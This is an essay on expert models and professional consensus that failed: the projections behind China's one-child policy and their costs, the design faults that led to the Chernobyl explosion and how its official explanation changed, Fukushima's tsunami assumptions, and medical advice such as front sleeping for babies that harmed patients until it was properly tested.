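According to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, by Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), the team also put China's "optimal population" for about 2080 at 700 million or less, and argued that only a fertility rate close to one would achieve it. The two equations do not produce that number. A control model calculates how to reach a target, but someone has to justify the target on other grounds, and the precision of the calculation can easily make the target look just as scientific.

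The upper projections depend almost entirely on fertility staying constant. In the model, each generation has b ÷ 2.19 times as many births as the one before. The table below starts with a generation of 100 births and covers the next three generations, or roughly eighty years.

| Children per woman | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 throughout | 137 | 188 | 257 |
| 3.0, then 2.19 | 137 | 137 | 137 |
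| 3.0, then 2.19, then 1.5 | 137 | 137 | 94 |
| 1.5 throughout | 68 | 47 | 32 |

The first three rows start with the same fertility, so nobody could tell them apart for a generation. By the third generation, one has nearly three times as many births as another.

Song took his starting fertility rate of 3.0 children per woman from a 1975 survey, but more reliable data later put that year's rate at about 3.6. *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) quotes a footnote in which Song and his colleague Yu Jingyuan say that the difference "has no effect for population projection". Held constant, a rate of 3.6 would make the third generation 73% larger than a rate of 3.0 would. The footnote is defensible only if the 3.0 projection was never meant as a forecast, yet its figure of more than four billion was the one that frightened people.

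### What the model left out

The most obvious omission was the recent fall in China's fertility, from almost six children per woman in 1970 to under three by 1979, one of the fastest declines on record. White (2016) reports in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context* that urban fertility was already about 1.5 in 1978. For fertility to stay at 3.0 for a hundred years, the decline would have had to stop at once and never resume.

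Whyte and colleagues attribute most of the fall in fertility to a coercive 1970s campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which enforced late marriage, long gaps between births and limits of two or three children. A reasonable fear that fertility would rise again if the pressure eased would have been an argument for continuing that campaign, but it does little to support a limit of one child.

Song's model also did not account for how families might respond. When the one-child limit began, the authorities stopped enforcing late marriage, apparently reasoning that a woman's age at marriage no longer mattered if she could have only one child. Couples promptly began marrying about two years younger. First births that would have been spread over later years came close together, which accounts for at least 16% of the rise in fertility in 1981. In the same years, the government was breaking up the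 collective farms, which gave peasant households a new use for children's labour and weakened the officials who policed births.

The model also did not distinguish couples with a son from couples with a daughter. A daughter usually joined her husband's family when she married, so for most villagers a son was the only source of support in old age. The couples whose first child was a girl, about half of the total, therefore had a strong reason to defy the limit.

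Ageing was missing from the goal rather than from the model, which tracked every age group and so showed the population ageing. Tian even published an article on the subject in the *People's Daily* in March 1980. But the goal was a total number of people, so a country with few workers and many pensioners counted as a success if the total was low enough. The equations also included no penalty for lowering b, though in practice officials could lower it only by acting on women's bodies.

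### The objections and what became of them

Liu Zheng and two colleagues at People's University had proposed a milder policy in March 1979. They wanted the state to encourage couples to have only one child and to stop third births, but they did not oppose a second. Liang, who attended the Chengdu conference, warned that a one-child rule would age the population and leave many peasants with nobody to support them. He proposed a limit of two children, with late marriage and a long gap between births.

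Liang's plan would probably have met the official target. John Bongaarts and Susan Greenhalgh calculated in 1985 that it could keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. Song's own projections also allowed for a looser policy than the one the leaders chose, since the population never exceeded 1.17 billion at an average of 1.5 children per woman. Liang adds that, based on 1982 census data, a true one-child policy would have led to a population of only 1.06 billion by 2000, far below the target.

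In September 1981 the party's Secretariat came close to allowing every rural couple a second child. It dropped the idea after most provincial party leaders asked for strict control that December and none argued for relaxation. In 1982 it decided to let rural couples with "real difficulties" have a second child. The exception was meant for families whose first child was a girl, but officials kept the wording vague for fear of encouraging the preference for sons. Many local governments used the vagueness to keep refusing permission. The party endorsed the exception more firmly in 1984, and by Liang's account it reached the whole country only in about 1992.

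Liang did get a trial of his plan, in Yicheng county, Shanxi province. Fertility there stayed low under a two-child limit, and critics of the national policy often cited it as proof that the stricter limit was unnecessary. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because enforcement in Yicheng was also highly coercive, as Yan Wei and Li Zhang found in 2014. The county's birth rate was also below the provincial average in the 1940s, long before the trial, and rose above it after 2000.

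### Did Song's model decide the policy?

The anthropologist Greenhalgh is the main source for the view that Song's work led to the one-child policy. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) argues that between 1978 and 1980 Song used the resources and self-confidence of defence science to redefine the population problem. In her account, he modified the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily" and persuaded the leaders that one child for all was the only way out. The publisher's summary of her later book, *Just One Child*, says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" policymaking. White likewise writes that the scientists convinced Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, that the limit was necessary. Bacaër's history takes most of this episode from Greenhalgh, so it does not count as separate support. It also makes a more cautious claim, that Song's work was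 one influence among several.

The dates are a problem for the strong version of this account. In February 1978 the premier, Hua Guofeng, promised to bring population growth below 1% a year within three years. That June the government's birth-planning group, under Vice-Premier Chen Muhua, met to work out how. By October the party had approved the formula "one is best, two at most". In January 1979 a national meeting of birth-planning officials called for economic penalties on couples who had a second child. The official reporting forms for that year already had a column for couples holding one-child certificates.

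Song's team did not present its projections to population specialists until December 1979. Qian and others exchanged letters with Chen in February 1980, and Liang infers from these letters that she had not known of the work before then. By that time, he writes, the policy was already in motion and could not be called back.

Liang could not find the original records of the June 1978 meeting, so his evidence has gaps. Whyte and colleagues also call the record of the decision unclear, but they agree that leaders were considering a one-child limit in 1978. In *Modifying China's One-Child Policy*, Whyte describes Song's projections as "the rationale the CCP leaders were looking for".

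This seems to me the better reading. The leaders already wanted a drastic limit, and the model made it look necessary, which would have made it harder for someone like Liang to argue for two children. If so, Song is a good example of an expert who gives planners a reason to stop looking at alternatives, rather than one who leads them somewhere they did not mean to go.

### Coercion, missing girls and an ageing population

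The one-child policy did not kill on the scale of the famine, but it counts as a catastrophe here because it injured so many people. In 1983, the worst year, China carried out 20.7 million sterilisations, 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices. Many of these, though not all, were forced. Local officials had sterilisation targets to meet, and White reports that they sterilised many women who had finished having children years before and were using contraception successfully. Officials took some pregnant women to clinics by truck. Some villagers attacked or killed birth-planning officials, and some killed newborn daughters.

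This force had surprisingly little effect at first. Fertility dropped in 1980, rebounded, and fluctuated for most of the decade. It fell clearly below replacement only around 1990, as the economy was growing quickly and the party began to deny promotion to officials who missed their birth targets.

From the mid-1980s, couples increasingly used abortion to avoid having a girl. Without sex selection, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. In China, the number of boys per 100 girls was about 118 in the 2010 census and about 111 in the 2020 census.

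China had about 1.26 billion people in 2000, so it missed the target of 1.2 billion. The target was meant to help China reach an income of roughly $1,000 per person by the same year. Bacaër notes that China reached about that income anyway.

The government announced in October 2015 that all couples could have two children, and in 2021 it raised the limit to three. Officials had expected the first change to add more than thirty million people to the workforce by 2050, according to The China Story's *Population and the Economy*. Births fell instead. Fertility is close to one child per woman, according to Wenxuecity (2024). Song's team had presented that level as a goal, but the government now regards it as a threat. Official figures for 2025 show 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths. The population fell to about 1.405 billion, with roughly 23% aged 60 or over.

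Forecasters now expect China's population to shrink rather than grow. After the 2023 figures came out, researchers in Melbourne and Shanghai cut their projection for the end of the century from 597 million people to 525 million. A single year's data changed the forecast by 72 million people, which is a good reason to treat it as carefully as China's leaders should have treated Song's in 1980.

### How many births did the policy prevent?

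Chinese officials have long said that birth planning prevented 400 million births. The figure comes from a study that the birth-planning agency sponsored in the late 1990s. The study extended the 1950–1970 trend in China's birth rate in a straight line to 1998 and counted the difference between the births this implied and the actual births as births prevented, 338 million in all. Officials later rounded this up to 400 million. Some then moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the results of the earlier campaign.

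Whyte and colleagues call the claim "entirely bogus". They compare China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits. The average birth rate in those countries fell from about 36 per thousand people to 22 by 1998, while the official study assumed that China's would still have been above 28. They argue that economic growth would have lowered China's fertility after 1980 anyway.

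In *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, Goodkind (2017) used this comparison to argue against the people who had made it. He estimated that China would have had 520 million more people by 2015 if its fertility had followed the 16-country average since 1970, and 360 million more if it had followed Vietnam's. He attributed about 400 million of the 520 million to the one-child period. He also pointed out that China's fertility fell to 1.5 at an income of about $2,900 per person, while Taiwan's reached that level only at more than $27,000.

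Wang and colleagues replied that the 16 countries were meant only to show how crude the official method was. They also reconstructed Goodkind's calculation and found that it reaches 400 million only if, without the policy, fertility would have jumped from 2.8 in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980, which is not how fertility behaves in any country. The calculation also compares the one-child limit with having no birth control programme, when the realistic alternative was some version of the two-child limit that Liang had proposed. They suggest Thailand as a better guide, since fertility there followed a similar path without coercion.

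The objection about the leap refutes the figure of 400 million for the one-child policy alone. It is a weaker objection to Goodkind's totals for the whole period since 1970, and it is hard to believe that such heavy pressure had no lasting effect. Goodkind reports that critics have put the effect of the one-child policy at about 100 million births. That seems more plausible, though it too depends on how many children Chinese couples would otherwise have had.

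The figure of 400 million also helped keep the policy in place. In 2004 a group that included almost all of China's leading demographers gave the government a plan for phasing out the one-child limit. The birth-planning commission, whose existence depended on birth control, rejected the low fertility figures from the 2000 census and warned of a rebound. Its minister published the claim of 400 million two years later.

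The commission could point to a real problem with the census. Parents faced ruinous fines for an unauthorised child and local officials faced penalties for missing their targets, so both had reason to hide births. A low birth count could mean that couples were having few children or that they were hiding them, much as an empty granary in 1959 could mean hunger or hoarding. The policy took 35 years to correct, including eleven years after the demographers submitted their plan.

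## A wrong picture of a machine: the Chernobyl accident

Song Jian's model failed when he applied it to a field it did not fit, but a model can also fail in its own field. It may predict a machine's behaviour correctly through years of normal running, then predict the opposite of what happens in a rare state that nobody has tested. On 26 April 1986 an engineer at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, pressed the emergency stop button. Everyone in the control room had reason to think this would shut the reactor down, but within about ten seconds the core was breaking apart.

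Much of what outsiders know about that night comes from two International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports written by its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG). The group wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, four months after the explosion. It revised its view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, which also reprints the findings of a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg.

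A wrong understanding of how a machine works is easy to confuse with rule-breaking or a broken part. A rule-breaker may understand the machine and take the risk anyway, while a broken part no longer works as designed. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the machine would have been safe if everyone had obeyed the rules and every part had worked as designed.

The Chernobyl reactor could have exploded even if its operators had followed the rules. Shteynberg's commission described how an ordinary automatic reduction in reactor power, starting from full power and within the rules, could have brought the reactor to a dangerous state in about an hour. The rules would then have required an immediate shutdown, which could have caused the same explosion. The crew did break some rules that night, so the accident is not a pure example of a disaster caused by a wrong picture of the machine.

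### The reactor

Unit 4 was an RBMK, a reactor type that only the Soviet Union built. At full power it produced 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat, about a third of which became electricity. All power levels below are for heat.

A reactor runs on a chain reaction. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons. Power stays level if, on average, exactly one of those neutrons splits another nucleus. Reactivity is (k − 1) ÷ k, where k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

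A little over half a per cent of the neutrons appear seconds after the nucleus splits instead of at once. Engineers write this share as β. While reactivity is below β, the chain reaction depends on the late neutrons, and power changes slowly enough to control. Above β, the reaction can grow without them. If there were a thousand generations of neutrons a second, each half a per cent larger than the last, power would grow almost 150-fold in one second.

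Neutrons released by fission move too fast to split uranium efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. The RBMK's moderator was a stack of graphite blocks 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across. Water boiled as it flowed past the fuel in more than 1,600 vertical tubes in the graphite, and the steam drove the turbines.

The water also absorbed neutrons. When more of it turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, while the graphite kept slowing the rest. More steam therefore increased reactivity, which produced more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. In most Western reactors, water both cools the core and slows the neutrons, so boiling it away weakens the reaction.

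The designers knew about the effect but underestimated it. They calculated that if the core lost all its water, reactivity would rise to 2β and then drop below zero, so the reactor would shut itself down. In calculations made in 1980 and later, reactivity rose to 5β.

The effect also grew as the fuel aged. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* notes that a new RBMK core has a negative void coefficient. It contains about 240 extra absorbers to limit the reaction in the fresh fuel. Operators removed these as the fuel burned, which got more energy from each load but made the reactor more sensitive to steam. By April 1986, Unit 4 had one absorber left. At high power, the steam effect was offset because hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons. According to INSAG-1, the steam effect was the stronger of the two below about 20% of full power.

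Xenon poisoning made the reactor even harder to control at low power. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. When operators reduce the power, fewer neutrons are left to destroy the xenon, but the iodine already in the core keeps producing it. The xenon builds up for hours, and the operators have to pull out control rods to keep the reactor running.

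### Rods that could raise the power

The RBMK had 211 control rods, which absorb neutrons. The operating reactivity margin expresses the absorption from the rods still in the core as an equivalent number of standard rods. In normal running it was meant to be at least 26 to 30 rods. Below 26 the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to keep running, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down at once.

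The operators thought the margin mattered because they needed rods in the core to keep its power even. The core was so large that its regions behaved almost like separate reactors. Nobody had told the operators that the margin also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work, and nothing about the instruments suggested it. The computer that calculated the margin stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure, and no alarm sounded when the figure was too low.

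The shutdown depended on the margin because of how the rods were built. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, which kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod. This gave each rod a greater effect on reactivity, since raising it replaced a strong absorber with graphite instead of water. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. When the rod came down, the graphite first displaced this water, which raised reactivity at the bottom of the core.

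This hardly mattered when enough rods were partly inserted, because their absorbing ends started to work immediately. But when nearly all the rods were fully raised, the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up before the absorbers reached it. Shteynberg's commission cites later research on the shutdown's effects in its first seconds.

| Margin, in equivalent rods | Effect of the emergency shutdown |
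|---|---|
| About 30 | Reactivity falls strongly |
| About 15 | Reactivity falls by less than β in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Reactivity rises for the first eight seconds |

The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.

### The night of the test

The test was meant to make the station safer. If the station lost its outside electricity, its diesel generators would take some time to start. Engineers hoped that a turbine, still spinning after its steam supply stopped, could power the cooling pumps in the meantime. Attempts at Chernobyl since 1982 had failed, and Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without passing such a test. The planners treated the test as an electrical matter, so nuclear specialists gave it little attention.

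The crew began to reduce power at 01:06 on 25 April, with a margin of 31 rods. By 03:47 the reactor was at 1,600 MW. Xenon built up, and at 07:10 the margin was 13.2 rods, low enough to require a shutdown. The crew kept the reactor running. They had noted in the log that the computer's figure was unreliable because it left out twelve rods, but the commission assumes they knowingly broke the rule. They thought the low margin risked only uneven power, but it also weakened the emergency shutdown.

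At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The grid controller in Kiev then asked for a delay, and the reactor stayed at half power until 23:10. By then the margin had recovered to 26.

The test was supposed to run at 700 to 1,000 MW. At 00:28 on 26 April, with the power at about 500 MW, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another and the power dropped to 30 MW. The crew believed they could recover by withdrawing rods, and the ambiguous operating instructions seemed to permit it. They raised the power, but xenon was absorbing so many neutrons that they had to withdraw nearly all the rods. By about 01:00 the reactor was steady at 200 MW, and the crew could not raise it further.

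They decided to run the test at low power. In this reactor, as the commission put it, "low power levels proved to be the most dangerous ones", though most people would expect a reactor making less heat to be safer. No rule set a minimum power. The designers had no calculations of how steam or power affected reactivity below half power, so they could not have warned anyone.

At 01:03 and 01:07 the crew started a seventh and an eighth cooling pump so that enough would be running after the test. Extra cooling also looks cautious, but the water was now entering the core only about 3°C below boiling point, so a small rise in power could turn much of it to steam. Experts disagree about how far the pumps were to blame. INSAG thought the high flow made the core more sensitive, but Anatoly Dyatlov, the station's former deputy chief engineer, argued in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that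 this explanation was false. The commission mainly blamed the low power, and thought the extra pumps might even have slowed the runaway.

At 01:22:30 the computer recorded the state of the reactor on tape. The margin was by then about eight rods, but the crew did not know it. Engineers at the Smolensk station calculated the margin from the tape after the accident.

The test began at 01:23:04, when the crew cut the steam to the turbine. Four of the eight pumps slowed, and over the next 35 seconds the flow of water fell by 10 to 15%. The instruments showed nothing that called for action. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency button, for reasons the commission could not establish.

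The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite needed about three seconds to push out the water beneath it. Three seconds after the engineer pressed the button, alarms showed the power above 530 MW and climbing quickly. At 01:23:49 another signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The space around the core could withstand the steam from two burst channels, but more than two burst, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover. This tore the other channels and jammed the rods about halfway down.

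Some of this account is still inference. INSAG called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". In three Soviet computer models, the rods pushed the power towards the bottom of the core, but the surge in total power ranged from 3.5 to 80 times the starting level. None of the models reproduced the alarms at three seconds. A pump failure or a burst channel could also have set off the steam feedback. INSAG argued that it hardly matters which fault came first, since any of them could have destroyed the reactor.

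### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

The reactor's designers had seen both problems before. On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, and Chernobyl's operators never learned what had really happened. In May 1976 a commission of the ministry responsible for the design discussed how steam could raise reactivity, and the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, called for a faster shutdown system, which Chernobyl still did not have ten years later.

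Engineers discovered the fault in the rods in late 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They found the same fault during the start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4. That December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a power reduction might add reactivity. It thought a more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations".

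In February 1984 the chief design engineer's organisation told the RBMK stations that it intended to limit the number of fully raised rods to 150. It never did, and the limit might not have been enough anyway, since it would still have allowed a margin of three to five rods.

The stations did receive a warning, but only as notice of a coming change in the rules, and it did not tell operators that their emergency button might increase the reactor's power. INSAG reported a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never occur. NASA engineers had likewise tolerated a known fault in the space shuttle's booster seals before Challenger broke up, three months before the Chernobyl accident.

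Years of good results supported that view. RBMKs had run for more than 100 reactor-years, and INSAG-1 called Unit 4 the most successful of them. But nearly all that experience came from normal operation, so it was very weak evidence about a reactor at 6% power with almost every control rod withdrawn.

The Soviet system also made it easy to drop the matter. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry that developed the reactor. A representative of the Kurchatov Institute later admitted that long experience with military reactors had encouraged the belief that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. So the designers left the operators to do work that an automatic system should have done, and did not tell them what depended on it.

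The operators plainly trusted the button. The designers' sincerity is harder to judge, because they knew the fault existed. In the commission's view, they never calculated how bad the consequences could be. If so, they were reckless about a known danger but sincerely wrong about its size.

### Two official explanations

In August 1986 Soviet scientists presented their account of the accident to more than 500 experts in Vienna. They attributed it mainly to "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the crew. INSAG wrote its first report in the week after the meeting, with Soviet experts available to answer questions. It praised the "frank and open presentation" and largely accepted the explanation. It mentioned the positive void coefficient and the slow shutdown, but did not know about the fault in the control rods.

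Soviet officials soon heard that the reactor's design was at fault. On 1 May, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute told its director, A. P. Aleksandrov, that the control rods and the void coefficient were to blame. By 9 May he had written to the country's leaders. Experts from the power ministry reached a similar conclusion later that month. In June, Aleksandrov, whose own institute had supervised the reactor's design, chaired two meetings that put the whole blame on the plant's staff.

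Foreign analysts found the omission when some of them could not reproduce the published power surge in calculations that used the void coefficient alone. They looked for another source of reactivity and proposed the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in 1987, and INSAG-7 later withdrew or changed much of the case against the crew.

| INSAG-1, 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
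|---|---|
| Rules forbade continuous running below 700 MW | There was no such rule |
| An operator's mistake caused the fall to 30 MW | The cause is unknown |
| The computer gave the crew a clear warning about the margin | The crew did not have the figure |
| The crew blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and that shutdown might have destroyed the reactor too |
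| Disconnecting the emergency cooling broke the rules | The chief engineer could authorise it, and it did not affect the accident |
| The crew ran the reactor with too small a margin | They did, but did not know why it was so dangerous |

INSAG still thought the crew's critical actions were "most ill judged", especially their decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in an unexpected condition. The commission also listed several violations, including disconnecting the cooling. But a psychological study found that the staff were no better or worse than those at other Soviet stations, so replacing them with another ordinary crew would not have removed the danger.

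The reversal is a reason to distrust first explanations of disasters, particularly those that blame the operators. Investigators can learn from a log within hours who did what and when, but a design fault may show up only in calculations that take years, and the people best placed to make them often designed the machine. INSAG's members also seem to have made a sincere error. They later admitted that they had found the Soviet account plausible and had not tried to develop alternatives.

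An organisation's repairs can be better evidence of what it believes than its public statements. Less than six weeks after the explosion, Soviet authorities announced changes to the RBMK's rods and absorbers, which suggests they did not believe the staff alone had caused the accident. Yet a 2006 fact file from the European Nuclear Society still repeated the first explanation, attributing the accident to a crew that "switched off safety systems".

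INSAG-7 may also need revising. It relies heavily on Soviet investigators, and INSAG itself expected that new information might change its conclusions again. Volkov went further than INSAG and called such an accident inevitable, a view close to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents in complex systems.

### How many people died

INSAG-1 reported 31 deaths among staff and emergency workers, and 203 cases of acute radiation sickness. Some summaries, including *Nuclear Reactor Temperature Runaway* (Marsh, 2023), still use the figure of 31. That count leaves out deaths from later cancers, which account for almost all of the disagreement about the death toll.

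Doctors usually can't tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other, so researchers estimate deaths by multiplying a population's total dose by a risk per unit of dose. INSAG-1 put the dose to the European Soviet Union at about 2 million person-sieverts over 50 to 70 years. At a commonly used risk of 5 deaths per 100 person-sieverts, that would mean 100,000 deaths. Later studies reduced the dose estimate several-fold, which reduces the estimated deaths in proportion.

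INSAG-1 instead gave the expected harm as percentages. It forecast at most about 0.6% more cancers among the 135,000 evacuees, and probably about 0.03% more in most of the European Soviet Union, with an upper figure of 0.15%. Such increases are far too small to detect, but they can still mean many extra cases. If a third of a population would get cancer anyway, an increase of 0.03% is 1,000 extra cases for every 10 million people, and 0.15% is 5,000.

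In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries, estimated that the accident would eventually kill up to about 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people. The World Health Organization's figure of about 9,000 also covers people in less contaminated parts of those countries. A study led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis estimated about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a very wide range of uncertainty. Greenpeace estimated more than 90,000 deaths.

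Much of the variation in estimates of the death toll comes from how many lightly exposed people each estimate includes and whether it assumes that a tiny dose carries a proportionally tiny risk, which is still unsettled. A toll in the thousands seems most reasonable, and the evacuation alone was a very large loss.

### Changes to the remaining reactors

The Soviet Union kept its other RBMKs running and modified them. INSAG had to rely on what Soviet officials told it about the changes.

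| | Unit 4 in April 1986 | Other RBMKs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Void effect on reactivity | About +5β | About +β |
| Extra absorbers in the core | 1 | 80 to 90 |
| Normal margin, in rods | 26 to 30 | 43 to 48 |
| Margin that requires shutdown | 15 | 30 |
| Time to insert the control rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods in under 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest steady power | No limit | 700 MW |

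Engineers also redesigned the rods to remove the water beneath the graphite, displayed the margin in the control room, and made the emergency protection harder to switch off. In the first weeks after the explosion, they used a simpler stopgap, resetting the upper stops so that the raised rods already sat 1.2 metres inside the core. A similar measure had been possible since 1983, but for more than two years before the explosion the known fault had led to no change.

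### Fukushima

The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi is a useful check on whether Chernobyl was a purely Soviet failure, caused by secrecy and a weak regulator. Japan had private power companies, a free press and plenty of foreign expertise.

The station's designers in the 1960s assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on waves that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and later to 6.1. The four oldest reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

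On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the station's outside power. The running reactors shut down correctly and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site, including most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

Planners assumed that whatever cut off grid power would leave the backup generators unharmed. This was true of ordinary power cuts, but a single earthquake disabled both the grid and the generators. The error resembles the one at Chernobyl in that respect, although here the safety equipment was useless but did not make the reactors more dangerous, and the main mistake was about the sea rather than the machine.

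TEPCO had a warning too. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami at the Fukushima site could reach 15.7 metres, using a government panel's view of where large earthquakes might occur. Managers doubted the panel's view and asked outside engineers to study the method further. TEPCO gave the result to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Unlike the operators at Chernobyl, who lacked the vital information, TEPCO's managers had it but did not believe it enough to act.

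Japan's Onagawa nuclear station was built on a more cautious assumption. It was further north than Fukushima Daiichi and closer to the earthquake, and it faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its owner had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea, partly because the engineer Yanosuke Hirai had insisted on allowing for a much larger wave than recent records suggested. The reactors shut down safely, and people who had lost their homes took shelter in the station's gymnasium.

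## Agreement without a proper test: treatments that harmed patients

The Chernobyl operators lacked a fact that the reactor's designers had not passed on. Doctors work far more openly. They publish results, argue about them at conferences and see their own patients recover or die. Yet treatments that most doctors agreed on have sometimes killed patients for decades, usually because nobody had made the comparison that would have revealed the harm, not because anyone was hiding evidence of it.

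In this kind of failure, a profession adopts a treatment because the reasoning behind it sounds right, and each doctor's experience then seems to confirm it. But doctors can't see what would have happened to their patients without the treatment. They credit the treatment when a patient recovers and blame the disease, which everyone knew could kill, when a patient dies.

Most harmful treatments also do too little damage for one doctor to notice. Steroids for head injury raised the share of patients who died within two weeks from about 18% to 21%. A doctor who gave them to 100 patients could expect three extra deaths, but the number of deaths in a group that size commonly varies by four in either direction by chance. Doctors can more easily notice a harm that almost never occurs without the treatment, such as the limb defects that thalidomide caused. Asking colleagues doesn't help much, since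 they read the same textbooks and are no more able to detect the harm from their own patients.

A randomised trial provides the missing comparison. Researchers let chance decide which patients get the treatment and which get a placebo (a dummy version) or the usual care. In a large trial, the two groups will be much alike in age, severity of illness, and even things nobody thought to measure. Any difference in deaths then comes from the treatment or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how much luck is likely to contribute. With 5,000 head injury patients in each group, luck typically contributes less than one percentage point, so a gap of three points is very unlikely to be due to luck alone.

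### Laying babies on their front

In the 1940s, most books on baby care told parents to lay babies on their backs or sides. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* still recommended the back in its 1955 edition but switched to the front in 1956. Spock later explained that a baby lying on its back was "more likely to choke on the vomitus" and might get a flat patch on its head. Other authors repeated these arguments, which were plausible but untested. A few disagreed, including one who in 1966 called front sleeping an American fashion and warned that babies might suffocate.

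In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues asked when doctors could have discovered the danger of front sleeping. They collected 83 books and pamphlets and found advice from 1943 to 1988 to put babies to sleep on their front. They also collected 40 studies of sleeping position and sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the sudden death of a baby without a known cause.

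Almost all of these were case–control studies, in which researchers compare babies who died with similar babies who lived. In one study from Avon, England, 93% of the 67 babies who died had usually slept on their front, compared with 58% of the 131 living babies. The odds of front sleeping were about 12 to 1 among the babies who died and 1.4 to 1 among the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about nine.

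Abraham Bergman, an American researcher, found that 85% of SIDS victims in a large US study were lying on their front. He claimed that this was much the same as in the general population, but he reported no data on living babies, so readers could not check the comparison. Gilbert and colleagues think his claim may have discouraged further research.

Gilbert and colleagues pooled the first two studies, from London in 1965 and Northern Ireland in 1970, and found an odds ratio of 2.93 for front sleeping compared with back sleeping. They conclude that the evidence of harm was available by 1970, but this relies a little on hindsight. The plausible range ran from 1.15 to 7.47, and the London results for each position appeared only in 1972, as a chart, so they had to get the exact numbers from the researcher. When they compared front sleeping with all other positions combined, the result was not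 statistically clear until 1986. Their more modest claim, that even an uncertain result should have prompted more research, is stronger. Nobody published a study of the question between 1970 and 1986, although several researchers were collecting data.

The advice itself also made the harm harder to see. Suppose front sleeping triples a baby's risk of death, and that among babies who sleep on their backs, 1 in 1,000 dies in low-risk families and 3 in 1,000 in high-risk families. If only the low-risk families follow advice to put babies on their fronts, their death rate rises to 3 in 1,000, the same as in the high-risk families, and front sleeping looks harmless. If the advice is reversed and again only the low-risk families follow it, their rate is 1 in 1,000, while the rate in high-risk families, whose babies now sleep on their fronts, is 9 in 1,000. Front sleeping then looks nine times as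 dangerous as back sleeping.

Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect and find signs of it in the real studies. The pooled odds ratio was 2.95 before the advice changed and 6.91 afterwards. Some parents may have been reluctant to admit using a position they now knew to be dangerous, which may explain part of the rise.

Britain began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. SIDS fell by 50–70% in Britain and many other countries as parents stopped putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the earlier advice to use that position had caused 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the first estimate crude. It assumes that, without the advice, the death rate in those years would have been the same as just after the campaign, and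 so attributes the whole fall to sleeping position.

### Oxygen for premature babies

Hospitals made oxygen a routine part of newborn care in the 1930s and early 1940s, and new incubators could supply it in high concentrations. More premature babies survived. According to *Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a history of the eye disease that followed, doctors believed oxygen was good for everyone and could not reliably monitor how much a baby received. Some babies breathed more than 70% oxygen for weeks, while ordinary air contains 21%.

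The disease, which damages the retina, was first reported in 1942. By 1954 it had blinded about 10,000 babies, according to *NeOProM*, the plan for a joint analysis of later oxygen trials. In 1953–1954 American hospitals tested whether oxygen was the cause by randomly assigning babies under 1,500 grams to either routine oxygen, at more than 50% for 28 days, or a reduced amount. *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype*, a review of the physiology, reports that death rates in the two groups were almost equal, at 22% and 21%, and that the reduced amount halved the rate of the blinding disease.

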